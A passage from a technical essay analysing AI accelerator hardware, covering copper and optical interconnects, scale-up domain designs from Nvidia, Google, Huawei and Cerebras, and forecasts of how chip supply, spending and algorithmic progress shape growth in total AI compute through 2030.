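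Most of these steps also raise costs in proportion to the performance they add. A package with twice as many dies and stacks has twice the speed and bandwidth, but it needs at least twice the silicon and is harder to assemble. It can save some board and link costs, and it keeps more of the work within one package. Speed per chip will therefore increase more than speed per dollar.

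## Links between chips, from copper to optics

Larger packages keep more data close to the arithmetic circuits, but the largest models still need hundreds or thousands of packages. From the V100 to Rubin, each Nvidia GPU's NVLink bandwidth rose tenfold, while its 16-bit speed and memory bandwidth rose much more. Designers have partly compensated by joining more GPUs in one scale-up domain. With copper links, a domain can hardly extend beyond one rack. Optical links can cross a building, but in late 2026 Nvidia was shipping them only for the slower networks between racks.

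### Why fast copper links are short

A signal fades exponentially along a copper cable. If one metre passes 1% of the signal's power, two metres pass 0.01%. The loss also grows with frequency. High-frequency current flows only near the surface of a wire, so the resistance rises roughly with the square root of frequency. The insulation also absorbs energy in proportion to frequency.

The fastest links now run at 224 Gb/s per lane. Each pulse has one of four voltages and so carries two bits, so a lane sends 112 billion pulses a second and uses frequencies up to about 56 gigahertz. At 448 Gb/s, the same method would need twice the frequency. A metre of cable that passes 1% of the power at 56 gigahertz would pass between 0.01% and 0.15% at 112 gigahertz.

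*Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) puts the reach of passive copper, which is cable without amplifiers, at about 1 metre at 224 Gb/s and tens of centimetres at 448 Gb/s. Engineers can extend this reach with a retimer, a chip that receives the fading signal and sends on a clean copy. But retimers increase power use and delay, as Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*.

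Nvidia seems to have run into this problem with Rubin. When it lowered Rubin's published memory bandwidth in September 2026, it also cut the NVLink figure from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second per GPU, TechRadar reports. According to Hardwareluxx, the links were reportedly unreliable at 56 gigahertz, so Nvidia reduced the frequency to 47. This explanation fits the numbers, since the frequency fell by 16% and the bandwidth by 17%.

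### Power and heat in one rack

A GPU that can send data only a metre needs its switches in the same rack. In the Blackwell rack, each of the 72 GPUs sends 900 gigabytes per second over 36 lanes and receives as much over another 36. Each lane is a pair of wires, so the rack contains 5,184 pairs. The rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly as much power as 12 servers with eight H100s each. An operator can spread those servers over several racks, but the 72 GPUs have to be in the same one.

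Nvidia's next rack design, Kyber, is for Rubin Ultra. DatacenterDynamics reported in March 2025 that the rack would draw 600 kilowatts. Cooling water that warms by 10 degrees must flow at about 3 litres per second through the Blackwell rack and 14 through Kyber. Supplying 600 kilowatts at about 50 volts would require 12,000 amperes, so Nvidia plans to use 800 volts, which lowers the current to 750 amperes. Patel and colleagues noted that the computing hardware fills the whole rack, so the power and cooling equipment needs separate racks.

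Optical links would let operators spread the GPUs out, but ordinary pluggable optics use much more energy than copper. When every link in a Blackwell rack is busy, the GPUs and switches exchange about 10^15 bits per second. Copper uses about 5 picojoules (5×10^-12 joules) per bit, or about 5 kilowatts for the rack. Pluggable optics use over 20 picojoules per bit, or more than 20 kilowatts, a sixth of the rack's total power draw.

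### Four kinds of link

A pluggable optical module fits into a socket on the front of a switch or server, so the signal must cross a circuit board as electricity before the module converts it to light. Co-packaged optics put the converter in the same package as the chip, which shortens the electrical path to millimetres. The table combines figures from Madhavan and colleagues with figures from *RailX* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a very large AI network.

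| Link | Bandwidth per mm of chip edge | Energy per bit | Reach | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between dies in a package | 1,317 GB/s | under 1 pJ | under 25 mm | 2 ns |
| Passive copper in a rack | under 128 GB/s | about 5 pJ | about 1 m | 100 ns plus travel |
| Pluggable optics | under 128 GB/s | over 20 pJ | over 10 m | 100 ns plus travel |
| Co-packaged optics | up to 128 GB/s | about 5 pJ | over 10 m | 100 ns plus travel |

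A millimetre of chip edge can therefore send ten times as much data to a neighbouring die as to another package. To keep the chips busy, software must do ten times as much arithmetic on each byte that leaves the package as on each byte that stays inside it.

The gap widens as packages grow, because the number of chips rises faster than the length of the package's edge. Two square chips side by side have two edges facing each other and six facing outward. At the densities in the table, they have 3.4 times as much bandwidth between them as to the outside. In a square of 25 chips, 80 edges face another chip and 20 face outward, so the ratio is 41. Engineers therefore run tensor parallelism, which produces the most traffic, between neighbouring chips and use the outside links for methods that send less data.

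Feng and colleagues designed their network, RailX, around this gap. Chips in a package combine their results over the short links before sending anything out over fibre. The team estimates that connecting 200,000 chips this way would cost about $1.3 billion, or $6,500 per chip, but RailX is still only a proposal.

Better optics might close the gap. Madhavan and colleagues describe Passage, a Lightmatter product that stacks a processor on top of an optical layer so data can leave from anywhere on the chip's face. Each fibre is 0.127 millimetres wide and carries about 1.8 terabits per second in 16 colours of light. That is roughly 1,760 gigabytes per second per millimetre, more than the table's figure for links inside a package. Passage uses 4.3 picojoules per bit. These specifications cover one product and don't include its cost or failure rate.

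### From 8 GPUs to 72 and beyond

The simplest way to build a scale-up domain is to link every chip directly to every other. AMD did this with the eight GPUs of its MI300X platform, each of which needs seven links. With 72 GPUs, each would need 71 links, and two GPUs exchanging data would use only 1/71 of their bandwidth. Nvidia's rack sends all traffic through switches instead, so any two GPUs can use their full bandwidth.

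Rubin keeps the 72-GPU rack and its copper links. By November 2026, Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). AMD's planned Helios rack also joins 72 GPUs, each with 3.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

The names of Nvidia's larger systems are confusing because the company has changed what it counts. In 2025, "NVL576" meant a system of 144 packages with four dies each, according to heise's *Kyber Rack* (2026). A year later it meant 576 packages in eight racks, a system four times as large.

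Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, describe the roadmap as of March 2026. Kyber would connect 144 Rubin Ultra packages with copper. The new NVL576 would use copper inside each rack and co-packaged optics between racks, but they expected Nvidia to build it only in small numbers for testing. For the Feynman generation, planned for 2028, eight Kyber racks would form a domain of 1,152 packages. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, said that system would be all optical, but Patel and colleagues expected copper to remain inside each rack.

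The step from 72 to 144 GPUs may be delayed. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, July 2026) reports SemiAnalysis's finding that Nvidia was struggling with Kyber's midplane, a large circuit board that replaces the cables, and had dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap was unchanged, according to TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026). If SemiAnalysis is right, Nvidia's largest domain in volume production will stay at 72 GPUs from 2024 until at least 2028.

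### Google, Huawei and Cerebras

Other companies have made different trade-offs. The bandwidths in the table are totals for both directions. The figures for Google, Huawei and Cerebras come from the companies themselves, except for the power of Huawei's system, which SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025.

| System | What the maker counts | Domain size | Bandwidth per unit | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
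| Nvidia H100 server | Packages of one die | 8 | 0.9 TB/s | 10 kW per server |
| Nvidia Blackwell rack | Packages of two dies | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | 120 kW per rack |
| Nvidia Rubin rack | Packages of two dies | 72 | 3 TB/s | – |
| Google Ironwood | Packages of two dies | 9,216 | 1.2 TB/s | about 70 kW per rack |
| Huawei CloudMatrix384 | Packages of two dies | 384 | 0.8 TB/s | about 35 kW per rack |
| Cerebras CS-3 | Wafers | 1 | 0.3 TB/s | 23 kW per machine |
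| Nvidia Kyber (announced) | Packages of four dies | 144 | – | 600 kW per rack |

Google's domain is 128 times as large as Nvidia's because each TPU links directly to only six neighbours, rather than equally well to every chip. The links form a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose opposite faces are joined. Copper connects the 64 chips in a rack, and fibre connects the racks through optical switches that redirect light without converting it to electricity. Google can use those switches to route around a broken rack.

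Data for a distant chip has to pass through many others. If the 9,216 chips form a grid of 16 by 24 by 24, only 768 links connect one half to the other. At 0.2 terabytes per second per link, each chip's share of the bandwidth to the other half is about 33 gigabytes per second, under 3% of its total bandwidth. This matters little when chips pass partial results around a ring, because each one sends data only to its neighbours, but much more for a mixture of experts, where any chip may have to send a token to any other. Feng and colleagues criticise the torus for this reason.

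Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its Ascend 910C has about a third of the 16-bit speed of a GB200. CloudMatrix384 spreads 384 of them over 16 racks and uses only optical links to join them through two layers of switches. The system does about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as a Blackwell rack and uses nearly five times the power. Most of the extra power goes to the less efficient chips, so the comparison is a poor measure of how much power the optics use. Huawei has announced a successor for the end of 2026, with 8,192 chips and 2 terabytes per second of link bandwidth per chip.

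Cerebras avoids most links between chips by leaving the wafer whole. Its processor covers about 54 reticles and has 44 gigabytes of SRAM. The links on the wafer carry a total of 214,000 terabits per second, while the connection to the outside carries 1.2 terabits per second in each direction, about 180,000 times less.

The narrow connection between wafers works well for some ways of dividing a model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so it needs four wafers. If each wafer holds a quarter of the layers, it passes on only about 16 kilobytes per token, which takes a tenth of a microsecond. Splitting each layer across the wafers would send far more data through the connection.

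### Where the delay comes from

Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so it covers 100 metres in half a microsecond. Electrical signals in a cable move at a similar speed. The table gives the total delay between two GPUs in the same rack and between two that are 100 metres apart with three switches between them. It uses Feng and colleagues' figures of about 100 nanoseconds for each link and at least 200 nanoseconds for each switch.

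| Source of delay | Same rack, one switch | 100 metres, three switches |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 10 ns | 500 ns |
| Converting and encoding the signal | 200 ns | 400 ns |
| Switching | 200 ns | 600 ns |
| Total before software | 410 ns | 1,500 ns |

The totals are rough because the switch time may already include some of the conversion time. But they show that distance causes only about a third of the longer delay and almost none of the shorter one.

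Fast links introduce errors, and correcting them takes time. The sender adds extra bits to each block of data, and the receiver needs the whole block before it can correct it. A standard Ethernet block has 5,440 bits, which take 27 nanoseconds to arrive at 200 Gb/s. Xu and colleagues report that several new scale-up links offer a code with blocks half as long, which halves the wait but corrects fewer errors.

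Software often takes longer than everything in the table. In the ten-microsecond all-reduce among eight H100s, for example, each GPU has to start the right program, and all of them wait for the slowest. In many systems the server's CPU also has to start each transfer. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that new algorithms from Nvidia could cut the delay for small messages to a quarter on existing hardware.

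Xu and colleagues show how little time GPUs have to communicate when a model must reply quickly. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and if each layer is split across GPUs, the GPUs must combine their results about twice per layer. If the model produces a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds and spends a tenth of that time on communication, each exchange must finish in 4 to 10 microseconds. Each exchange carries only 33 kilobytes per token, which a Blackwell GPU sends in about 0.04 microseconds. More bandwidth would therefore hardly shorten the exchange, but better software and fewer switches would help.

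Distance also contributes little to the latency wall for training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed 9 microseconds per multiplication, and moving two GPUs from 100 metres apart to 10 would save less than half a microsecond.

### Co-packaged optics in 2026

Nvidia announced its first switches with co-packaged optics in March 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, TSMC start shipping next-gen CPO switches for AI data centers* reports that the Ethernet version began shipping to selected partners in June 2026. 张 reports in *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入"硅光时代"！* that it was in full production by August. In November the cloud company Lambda said it had connected more than 10,000 Blackwell GPUs in Quebec with Nvidia's optical switches. Rojas (2026) reports in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* that the companies call it the first large deployment to run production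 AI work.

All of these switches belong to scale-out networks. Lambda's racks still use copper to connect their 72 GPUs. In June, Nvidia's head of networking, Gilad Shainer, said the company uses copper wherever it can because it is cheap and reliable and uses little power (聯合新聞網, *研發走向量產！輝達結盟台積電布局CPO交換器 下半年產能點火*).

NVIDIA claims that the new switches use a fifth as much power per port as pluggable optics. At 20 picojoules per bit, one end of a pluggable 1.6-terabit link uses about 32 watts, so the new switches would save about 26 watts per port. A network with three layers of switches needs five switch ports for each GPU. With 100,000 GPUs, the saving would be about 13 megawatts, or 7% of what 100,000 Rubin GPUs would draw at 1,800 watts each. This saving is useful but won't change how fast total compute grows.

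The number of ports may matter more. Nvidia's largest optical switch has 512 ports, so two layers of these switches can join about 131,000 GPUs, compared with about 8,000 for 128-port switches. A large cluster could therefore do without a third layer, which would save money and remove two switches from the longest paths.

Reliability is the main argument against putting optics inside the scale-up domain. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that optical cables fail up to 100 times as often as passive copper. Replacing all the copper NVLink connections in a cluster of 10,000 Blackwell GPUs would take about 90,000 optical links at 800 Gb/s. If each link failed once in 200 years on average, the cluster would have more than one failure a day.

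Nvidia claims its optics are ten times as resilient as pluggable ones, which would reduce the failures in this example to one every eight days. Even then, optical links could fail up to ten times as often as copper. A technician can replace a pluggable module in minutes, but Nvidia solders its optical converters into the switch package. It keeps the lasers in separate modules and uses 75% fewer of them. Lambda's cluster should provide the first good evidence on failures, if someone other than the seller publishes it.

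Prices are harder to judge because Nvidia's announcements cover power and reliability but not cost. For ordinary networks, Feng and colleagues estimate $2,000 for an optical link with its modules and $40,000 for a large switch. At those prices, a three-layer scale-out network adds 22% to the cost of a $3 million Blackwell rack, and optical links make up two-thirds of the added cost. They also attribute nearly 30% of the rack's own price to NVLink. That figure is probably too high, because they subtract only the price of the processors, so it also includes cooling, power supplies and assembly.

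聯合新聞網's *CPO交換器正式跨入量產 輝達、博通小量出貨但三大瓶頸浮現* reports that the research firm TrendForce sees three supply bottlenecks: too few working optical converters, too little capacity to make optical chips, and competition with AI processors for advanced packaging. TrendForce expects large volumes in 2027 and 2028.

The case for much larger optical domains is based on simulation. Madhavan and colleagues simulated up to 1,152 GPUs in one optical domain and compared them with racks of 72 that communicate over a slower network. For one large model on Nvidia's B300, the optical system processed prompts 2.2 to 2.9 times as fast. But they gave each optical GPU four times the bandwidth and reported the best result from each series of tests, so typical gains would be smaller.

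### Has bandwidth kept up with arithmetic?

The table shows each GPU's speed without sparsity divided by its NVLink bandwidth in both directions. A higher number means software must do more arithmetic for each byte it exchanges.

| GPU | NVLink bandwidth | 16-bit FLOP per byte | 8-bit FLOP per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 0.3 TB/s | 420 | – |
| A100 (2020) | 0.6 TB/s | 520 | – |
| H100 (2022) | 0.9 TB/s | 1,100 | 2,200 |
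| GB200 (2024) | 1.8 TB/s | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| Rubin (2026) | 3.0 TB/s | 1,300 | 5,800 |

Bandwidth hasn't kept up with compute. At 16 bits, the ratio of compute to bandwidth has more than tripled since 2017, though it fell slightly with Rubin. At 8 bits, which more developers now use, it doubled in a single generation. Nvidia gave Rubin less bandwidth than it originally promised, which made the 8-bit ratio worse, but the ratio would have reached 4,900 even without that cut.

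Scale-out network bandwidth has kept up better with arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists Rubin at 1.6 terabits per second per GPU in each direction, four times as much as the H100. Rubin's 16-bit speed is also four times the H100's, so the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth hasn't changed at 16 bits. At 8 bits, arithmetic has again grown about twice as fast as bandwidth.

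Feynman will be the best test of whether optics can let bandwidth catch up with compute, because Nvidia can't simply double the speed of each copper lane again. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia couldn't get 448 Gb/s lanes to work for that generation. If Feynman doubles Rubin's 8-bit speed, it will need 6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth per package to keep Rubin's ratio of bandwidth to compute, and nearly 13 to return to Blackwell's. A Feynman system that ships in volume with 13 terabytes per second, and keeps most of that bandwidth between racks, would show that optics have let bandwidth catch up. If it ships with less than 6, or if the 1,152-GPU version remains a demonstration, the gap will still be growing.

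## What slower hardware gains would mean for total AI compute

Rising spending has recently added more to total AI compute than better chips have. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. A dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Together, these rates give growth of 2.5 times a year, which matches the growth Epoch AI has measured since 2024 in the combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter. The match is partly luck, because capital spending also pays for buildings and ordinary servers.

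If chips stopped improving while spending kept rising at that pace, the compute sold would still grow 1.7 times a year.

### Better chips and more chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers, each on a single campus. From 2019 to early 2025, the 16-bit speed of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so they seem to have contributed equally.

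That split overstates the contribution of better chips, because they also cost more. The hardware cost of the leading systems grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, so a dollar bought only about 32% more speed each year. On a logarithmic scale, extra spending accounts for 70% of the growth and cheaper computing for 30%. Power use doubled every year, even though speed per watt rose by 34% a year.

The growth rate also depends on where the count begins. Summit, a US government machine that led in 2019, had 27,648 V100s. Colossus, the xAI system that led in March 2025, had 200,000 chips of the H100 generation. It had 7.2 times as many chips as Summit, each 7.9 times as fast, so it was 57 times as fast overall, which works out to growth of 1.9 times a year over six years. Summit was unusually large for its time, so starting from it gives a lower rate than the one Pilz and colleagues got by fitting a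 trend to all the systems that ranked in the top ten when they started up.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times. This is faster than the performance of the machines has grown, because developers have used more chips, better chips and longer runs. Training costs grew 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so each dollar bought about 43% more training compute every year.

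Run length can't contribute to growth in training compute for much longer. Epoch AI found that run length has grown 1.4 times a year, and expects the leading runs to reach nine months, about the longest worthwhile length, around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times, unless developers added chips faster. Slower hardware progress would weaken the case for stopping at nine months, though, because developers would gain less by waiting for newer chips.

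The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of that year. If they keep growing a third faster than the world total, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the supply of chips.

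### A hundred times more compute in four years

Suppose a developer wants a system 100 times as fast as its present one in four years. If price-performance improves by a fraction g each year, the new system must cost

100 / (1 + g)^4

times as much as the old one. The same formula gives the increase in power, with the yearly gain in speed per watt in place of g. The table starts from Colossus as it was in March 2025, when it had cost about $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts.

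| Yearly gain | Increase in cost or power | Cost of the new system | Power of the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 times | $700 billion | 30 GW |
| 10% | 68 times | $480 billion | 20 GW |
| 35% | 30 times | $210 billion | 9 GW |
| 49% | 20 times | $140 billion | 6 GW |

With no gain in price-performance, this one system would cost about as much as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together planned to invest in 2026. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, puts that total at almost $700 billion.

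Speed per dollar and speed per watt needn't improve at the same rate. If speed per watt rose by only the 18% a year that TSMC expects from its logic processes, the system would need about 15 gigawatts, whatever the chips cost. So far the two have roughly kept pace. Epoch AI finds that the watts drawn per dollar of AI chips have stayed about the same, so a company that doubles its spending on new chips needs about twice as much electricity to run them.

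Pilz and colleagues projected almost the same system by extending their trends to June 2030. It would run at 2×10^22 FLOP/s, 100 times the speed of Colossus, and would use 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. Their projection spans over five years instead of four, so it implies smaller yearly gains, of about 27% in speed per dollar and 26% in speed per watt.

The largest sites are ahead of that projection for now. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre, Colossus 2, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s by November 2026, and the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would reach 20 million H100-equivalents in early 2029. But Meta's planned Hyperion site, which Epoch AI expects to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, would be well below that trend.

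The formula applies to new purchases, but total compute also includes chips bought in earlier years, so it reacts more slowly. Suppose the amount of compute bought each year has long grown by a factor of 2.5 annually and then stops growing, and that every chip stays in service. Total compute still grows by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third. If a flat budget instead buys 32% more speed each year, total compute grows by 79%, 58% and 49%. A slowdown in both chips and spending would take a few years to show fully in the total.

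Slower progress would also keep old chips useful for longer. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. If speed per dollar grows 35% a year, it reaches 3.3 times its starting level after four years, compared with less than 1.5 times at 10% a year. At the slower rate, owners would have less reason to replace their chips, and more of each year's purchases would add to total compute.

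### Shortages that money and time can relieve

Physical limits, such as the resistance of thin copper wires and the minimum voltage of ordinary transistors, can raise the price of computing. So can shortages of lithography machines, packaging lines, memory or electricity. More spending cannot change the physical limits, but a shortage ends once someone builds more. The price of an old chip helps distinguish the two causes. CNAS reports that renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. The chip has not become any harder to make since 2022, so the increase must come from a shortage.

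In 2024 and 2025, the most common constraint on new AI compute was electricity for data centres. By 2026 it was chips, and CNAS considers logic wafers and memory to be in shortest supply.

TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late that year they have run near or above 100%, partly because TSMC has postponed maintenance. Customers have already booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. AI companies previously got more wafers by outbidding phone makers, and they still seem to have room to do this. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025. But the newest AI chips need particular processes, especially 3-nanometre, and TSMC reserves some capacity for steadier customers such as Apple.

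The same four designers used over 90% of the world's HBM, so they can't get much more by outbidding others for existing stacks. Memory makers can switch production from ordinary DRAM, but HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

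Packaging shows how quickly a bottleneck can ease. According to Epoch AI, it was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and by May 2026 CNAS considered packaging less of a problem than wafers and memory. Packaging shortages still affected some buyers, and analysts reportedly cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million because of them.

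Shortages of wafers and memory take longer to fix because a new chip factory takes two to four years to build. CNAS attributes the wait largely to clean rooms, the dust-free halls that house the lithography machines, and doesn't list the machines among the tightest constraints. But ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, so they could become the next bottleneck once the clean rooms are ready.

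Today's shortage began when TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although the AI boom had already started. They had reason to be careful, because customers had ordered twice as much as they needed during the pandemic shortage and memory makers were losing money when the boom began. The manufacturers are now investing much more, but TSMC's C.C. Wei said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027.

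Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. One supplier's increase doesn't end the shortage, but it is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on output.

Electricity remains a constraint for some companies. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that chips had become theirs. A power shortage can also worsen the chip shortage, because companies that expect to lack power order fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. But developers can build gigawatt data centres in about two years, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a training run's GPUs would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs. A company that can afford the chips can probably afford the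 power, if it plans early enough.

### How forecasts treat hardware

Once supply catches up, growth depends on how much companies spend and how much compute each dollar buys. The forecasts below differ more on spending than on chips.

| Forecast | Growth in compute | Assumed hardware gains |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | About 4 times a year, to a feasible run of 2×10^29 FLOP by 2030 | 28% a year per watt, plus a doubling from 8-bit training |
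| Nesov | 3.7 times a year until about 2028, then 1.5 times | 48% a year per dollar, for a whole data centre |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 times a year at the leading labs, slowing within a few years | About 30% a year per dollar |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | 5 times a year through 2030 | Recent trend continues, at 49% a year per dollar |

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast estimates what would be feasible, not whether anyone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for it. Because Epoch AI expected power to run short first, its main hardware assumption is about speed per watt rather than price-performance. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts to train, and scaled up to a run of 2×10^29 FLOP, which is 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long, which reduces the power needed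 to about 6 gigawatts. Without the fourfold gain from better chips, the run would need about 23 gigawatts. That is far too much for one campus by 2030, but within the 2 to 45 gigawatts that Epoch AI thought a developer might assemble across several sites.

Training compute has grown fast enough since then. Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, used about 5×10^26 FLOP in 2025, 12 times as much as Llama about a year earlier. Threefold growth each year from that level would reach 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. But the evidence after early 2025 is thin because the leading companies no longer publish enough to estimate their training compute.

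Epoch AI was wrong about which shortage would come first, at least for 2026, but chip supply still looks sufficient for 2030. By its figures, a run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need about 22 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. If one developer could devote a tenth of the world's compute to the run, the world total would have to grow elevenfold in five years, or by a factor of 1.6 each year, which is slower than in 2025, when it tripled.

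Nesov estimates that frontier training compute has grown about 14-fold every two years, while the cost of the training system has grown sixfold. At that rate, a system would cost about $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. He considers the 2028 system barely plausible and the 2030 system out of reach, unless AI becomes far more profitable or companies pool their resources. If spending stops growing, compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, which he estimates improves 2.2-fold every two years. An increase that took six years at the old rate would then take twenty.

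How much compute growth slows when spending levels off depends heavily on how fast chip price-performance improves. If it improves by 48% a year, as Nesov assumes, growth on a logarithmic scale becomes about 3.3 times slower. If it improved by only 10% a year, growth would become 14 times slower, and a tenfold increase in compute would take 24 years.

Spending may level off later than he expected. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Another tripling would take it to $150 billion in 2027, although this spending covers serving users as well as training. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the five largest builders' capital spending was about to exceed the cash from their operations. The builders can borrow or raise money from investors, but both depend on lenders and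 investors being confident that the revenue will come.

Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter supports Nesov's conclusion. Epoch AI argues that once the leading labs have taken most of the world's chips, they can keep growing their compute fourfold a year only if total capital spending more than doubles every year. If chips improve by 30% a year, spending would have to triple annually. Starting from Epoch AI's figure of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $9 trillion in 2029, roughly 9% of the world's present economic output.

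The most optimistic of the four also comes from Epoch AI. In its November dashboard, Epoch AI puts growth in training compute at 5 times a year and concludes that the trends "appear set to continue through 2030". Starting from Grok 4, that rate would lead to a training run of about 3.5×10^30 FLOP by the end of 2030. If costs also kept to their trend, such a run would cost about a thousand times as much as one did in mid-2025. In 2024, Epoch AI thought that power supplies could not support a run that large. The dashboard's rate could hold for another year or two, but it seems unlikely to last until 2030 unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

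Pessimistic forecasts have been wrong too. According to a 2023 calculation in Asterisk, if memory bandwidth were the limit, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and GPT-5 would not arrive until 2040. OpenAI released a model of that name in 2025, and Grok 4 used about 25 times the compute of GPT-4. The calculation used the improvement rate of ordinary DRAM, about 30-fold in 20 years, whereas HBM improved 21-fold in nine. It also left out the bandwidth gained by adding GPUs to a cluster, since each GPU has its own memory.

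### Better algorithms and AI-designed chips

If hardware improves more slowly, developers might make up the difference by getting more out of each operation. The cost of using AI has fallen much faster than the cost of chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of perhaps 1.3 to 1.5, and the remaining factor of 3 to 8 comes from other sources, including better algorithms, smaller models and possibly sellers accepting lower profits.

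These figures measure how cheaply people can get an ability that already exists. Gundlach and colleagues stress that much of the progress on the hardest tests came from models that cost more to run. If chips stopped improving, it would affect developers trying to build better models far more than businesses satisfied with last year's.

Algorithms are already improving, so they can make up for lost hardware gains only by improving faster than they do now. Suppose that every year algorithms triple the value of each operation and chips provide 35% more operations per dollar. A dollar then achieves about four times as much each year. If chips stopped improving, algorithms would have to quadruple the value of each operation every year to maintain that pace.

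Nesov doubts that the usual estimates of algorithmic progress apply to frontier models. He argues that many improvements help only with the models and tests of their time, so multiplying yearly gains together exaggerates the total. He prefers direct comparisons on the same data. In one, an improved transformer needed about a fifth as much compute as the original design from six years earlier. That is a gain of 31% a year, almost exactly the long-run rate for chips. The comparison leaves out mixtures of experts and everything developers do after the main training run, so this figure is probably too low. Another participant in the discussion pointed to cases with gains of around fourfold a year, though one of them covered little more than a year. The true rate for frontier models could be anywhere between the two.

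None of this adds to total compute. CNAS finds that growth in use has more than offset the savings from more efficient models, which could otherwise have reduced the demand for chips.

AI could also help improve the chips themselves. Chen and colleagues want designers to use AI at every stage, from exploring possible layouts to writing and checking the circuits. This is part of their plan for a thousandfold gain in efficiency, but a plan is not evidence that the tools work that well. With nearly the same transistors as in the H100, Nvidia's engineers raised Blackwell's 16-bit speed per die by only 11 to 26%. If AI tools doubled that gain in every two-year generation, speed per die would rise by 10 to 23% a year. That would be a valuable addition, but less than the 36% a year by which AI chips have been getting faster.

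Larger gains require new manufacturing processes, which are slow to develop. AI might suggest better materials or transistor shapes within months, but engineers would still have to make test wafers, find out why some chips fail, and build and equip the factories. Wei says all this takes five to seven years, so a process started with AI's help in 2027 would probably not produce chips in large numbers before 2032.
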